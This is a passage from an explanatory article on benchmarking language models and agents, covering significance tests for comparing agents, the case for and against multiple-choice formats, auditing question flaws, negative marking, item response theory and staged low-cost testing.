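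Comparisons between models are more precise than individual scores if all the models do the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score, so comparing the scores cancels out much of the error. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in how fast time horizons are growing than in the horizon of any particular model.

Even so, small tests often can't show which of two agents is better. Only the tasks on which the agents' results differ count towards the comparison. If one agent wins all five such tasks, two equally good agents would still produce a result that lopsided 6% of the time. With six out of six, the probability drops to 3%, below the usual 5% limit. On a 48-task test, the smallest gap that can pass this limit is therefore six tasks, or 12.5 percentage points.

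Srinivasan and Menzies applied this kind of test to seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks. On 48 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent cost $170.78, and a rival that scored 14.6 points lower, a gap of seven tasks, cost $34.16. The test found no significant difference between their scores. If one agent solved ten tasks that the other failed and failed three that the other solved, for example, it would lead by seven, but two equally good agents would differ by at least that much on those 13 tasks about 9% of the time.

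Across the seven benchmarks, there were 35 steps from a cheaper agent to a more expensive one with a higher score. In 27 of them, the improvement could have been chance. All four steps on USACO, which has 307 tasks, were statistically significant. Where the improvement could have been chance, the benchmark was too small to separate the two agents, and one may still be better than the other.

### The case for multiple choice

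*Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case for keeping the multiple-choice format. It converts the school maths problems in GSM8K, which have no answer options, into multiple-choice questions, using wrong answers that 60 open models had given as the distractors. On the machine used in the paper, a 32-billion-parameter model took seven hours on the original test and 13 minutes on the four-option version.

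The two versions ranked models similarly. Their scores were strongly correlated whether a question had two options or eight, with an average correlation of 0.86 for four options. Changing the distractors and shuffling the options moved a model's score by only about one point. Distractors made from random nearby numbers worked less well, with a correlation of 0.71, so it was worth collecting the models' own mistakes to use instead.

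The format also helped with weak models. On the original test, many models repeated themselves, failed to mark their final answer or wrote a computer program instead of solving the problem. The grading software counted these responses as wrong. With multiple-choice options, it could take the letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so it always got an answer. But that answer wasn't always informative. Two older models, BLOOM 7B and Pythia 6.9B, chose only B or C on 1,000 questions.

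Developers can use the same method while a model is still in training and can't yet write a complete solution. Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* describes multiple-choice versions of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading tests. Across eight base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, scores on these versions closely tracked those on the original tests. These versions ran 35 times faster on average, and up to 176 times faster for code.

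These savings come mostly from not letting the model write anything. Chandak and colleagues found that if the model writes out its reasoning first, answer matching costs no more than multiple choice. Marking multiple-choice answers is still almost free. The program that grades the multiple-choice part of *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a safety test, takes about 0.43 seconds for all of a model's answers.

Anyone can also re-mark a multiple-choice test and get the same result. A company that disputes its score has to find fault with a question, the answer key or the test settings, all of which the tester can publish. If an LLM judge marks the test, the company can also argue that the judge marked an answer wrongly, and a newer version of the judge may mark that answer in the company's favour.

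There is also evidence against multiple-choice tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, tested nine models in English and Chinese and found a relatively low correlation between their multiple-choice and long written answers to identical questions. This is compatible with the GSM8K result, because two models can rank in the same order on both versions of a test even if each model gets different questions right on each version. Zhang and colleagues also say their method suits only problems with one short answer, so it can't replace a test of essay writing.

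Their models were older and answered without reasoning. Raman and colleagues later used the same kind of converted questions and found that reasoning models scored much higher when they could see the options. Developers can therefore trust the multiple-choice version more for comparing partly trained models than for estimating what a finished reasoning model can do.

In some uses, a model's job is to choose between options. Balepur and colleagues recommend multiple choice for testing whether a model can check facts, understand a passage or compare answers. A search engine that uses a model to rank results needs it to recognise the best page. LLM judges also choose, so a test in which they pick the better of two answers resembles their work more closely than an essay would.

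### Writing better questions

Balepur and colleagues built the *BenchMarker* tool to check multiple-choice questions the way teachers do. It looks for shortcuts and for copies of the question online, and it applies 19 rules that educators have used for two decades. Some rules remove clues to the answer. For example, the options should be about equally long, and the right one shouldn't repeat words from the question. Other rules prevent confusion by requiring that the whole problem be stated before the options and that there be only one best answer.

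One commonsense question is "In the morning you return to work, in the evening you?" The answer is "leave work", which a model could choose just because "work" also appears in the question. The tank question breaks neither of these rules, but only one of its options is in the possible range. Following the rules therefore removes careless clues, but not every way to eliminate options.

For each rule, the tool uses the language model that agreed best with people in a test against 8,042 human judgements. The best single model scored 0.53 for agreement on writing flaws in AI benchmarks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tool is therefore useful for finding benchmarks with many flaws, but a person should still check any particular question before deleting it.

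In the audit of 12 benchmarks, HellaSwag questions broke 44% of the rules on average. Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules, and by that standard the tool flagged over 90% of the questions in seven of the benchmarks. Questions from student exams had fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or models, but more of the exam questions were online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites.

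Models scored 75% on questions with at least two writing flaws and 83% on the rest. The flaws may not have caused the difference, because the flawed questions may also have been harder. But removing the flawed questions changed the ranking of ten models more than removing the same number of random questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the questions found online left the order unchanged.

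Repairs can introduce new problems. In GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the share of questions with several right answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to fix flawed TruthfulQA questions, the share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the questions gained a new flaw. Benchmark makers therefore need to repeat the audit after each round of repairs.

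### Making guesses cost something

A second repair changes the scoring. With negative marking, a model may leave a question blank for 0 points, and a wrong answer costs points. If a wrong answer on a four-option test costs a third of a point, a blind guess is worth nothing on average:

¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0

If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a model that has ruled out two of four options still gains by guessing, because its expected score is ½ − ½ × ⅓, or a third of a point. With a penalty of d points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above d/(1 + d). A full-point penalty raises that threshold to 50%, so guessing between two remaining options gains nothing on average.

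A penalty for wrong answers favors abstaining over guessing, which matters in medicine or law, where a confident wrong answer can be worse than none. But the prompt has to state the penalty, and the model has to be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Otherwise the score partly measures how readily the model abstains. The penalty also has no effect on a model that correctly infers the hidden question from the options.

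Balepur and colleagues describe two related scoring methods. In one, the model gives a probability for every option and scores higher the more probability it puts on the right one. In the other, it crosses out options until it is unsure, and gets some credit for partial knowledge. Schools rarely use such scoring, partly because it makes students anxious, but the researchers think this isn't a concern when testing language models.

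Testers can also ask the same question several times with different options. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) considers whether a model's answers stay consistent when the choices change. A simple rule of this kind would give a model the point only if it answered three versions of a question correctly. With four options per version, a blind guesser would get the point 1.6% of the time instead of 25%, but the test would cost three times as much to run.

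### Finding the informative questions

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how useful each question is. It uses the same type of curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. A computer estimates these numbers together from a table of which models got which questions right.

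A question with difficulty 1 and discrimination a = 2 provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about a model's ability θ, where P is the probability that the model answers correctly. More information means a smaller error in the estimate of θ.

| Model's ability | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The question tells a tester most about a model that has an even chance of answering it. For a model with an ability of 3, the tester would need about 14 such questions to learn as much as one question reveals about a model with an ability of 1. Most questions on a saturated test are in this position for the best models. (On a multiple-choice test, a weak model's chance can't fall much below that of a lucky guess, so testers often add a minimum to the curve.)

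The method can also find bad questions. Suppose only one of ten models answers a question correctly. If that model is GPT-5, the question is probably hard. If it is the much weaker GPT-5 Nano, the answer key may be wrong. The success rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second case *a* is likely to be negative, because stronger models do worse. A tester can send such questions to an expert for review.

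Item response theory needs results from many models, and it doesn't provide new questions when the old ones become too easy. Its estimates also go out of date, because a question that had the right difficulty for last year's models may give almost no information about this year's.

### Cheap tests first

The same reasoning can reduce the cost of agentic tests. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The shorter test ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even when the agents were built on unfamiliar scaffolds, but it was much worse at predicting their scores on the full test. Ndzomga therefore recommends the short version for routine rankings and the full one when a benchmark is new, when its results seem to be drifting, or when models have made a major advance.

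Choosing tasks this way can make cost estimates inaccurate. Srinivasan and Menzies found that estimates based on medium-difficulty SWE-bench tasks were about 20% below the cost of running the full set. They got better value from successive halving, which gives every agent a small, equal budget, drops the lower-scoring half, and spends more on the rest. On SWE-bench, this method reached their target for 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task.

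That target was fairly easy to meet. The method met it if, in 80% of trials, it picked an affordable agent that the full test couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one. On two of the seven benchmarks, the full test couldn't distinguish any of the agents from one another. The saving was smaller when the method had to find the single best agent, or when task costs weren't known in advance.

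A developer can apply the same approach across types of test. Suppose it saves 200 versions of a model during training. Running all of them on the seven agentic benchmarks would cost about $160,000 at the median price of $800, and many of the early versions couldn't use the tools. Short multiple-choice tests could narrow the 200 to five, and the agentic tests would then cost $4,000. The developer could have human experts evaluate only the one or two versions it might release.

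This works only if the cheap test rarely drops a model that would have done well on the expensive one. A capable version might fail the cheap test because it refuses to answer or tends to pick option A. The developer can check for this by running a few of the rejected versions through the agentic tests. When testing whether a model is dangerous, the developer should let more versions through, because wrongly dropping one is a much more serious mistake.

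Whether to pay for the expensive test depends on how much a wrong decision would cost. The two SWE-bench agents that the test couldn't distinguish cost $3.56 and $0.71 per task. For a company with 500 software faults to fix, the better-scoring agent would cost about $1,400 more. If its 14.6-point lead is real, it would fix 73 more faults, at about $20 per additional fix. If the real lead is only 3 points, it would fix 15 more, at about $95 per additional fix.

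Suppose a programmer could fix each remaining fault in an hour for $50. The more expensive agent would be worth buying if its real lead is more than about 6 points. The company could estimate that lead more precisely by running both agents on 150 faults it has already fixed, which would cost about $640. With only 500 faults to fix, choosing the wrong agent would waste about $1,400 if the two are equally good, or about $2,200 if the 14.6-point lead is real. The extra test is hard to justify in that case, because it might not show which agent to buy. With 50,000 faults, the wrong choice would waste at least $140,000, so the same $640 test is much easier to justify.
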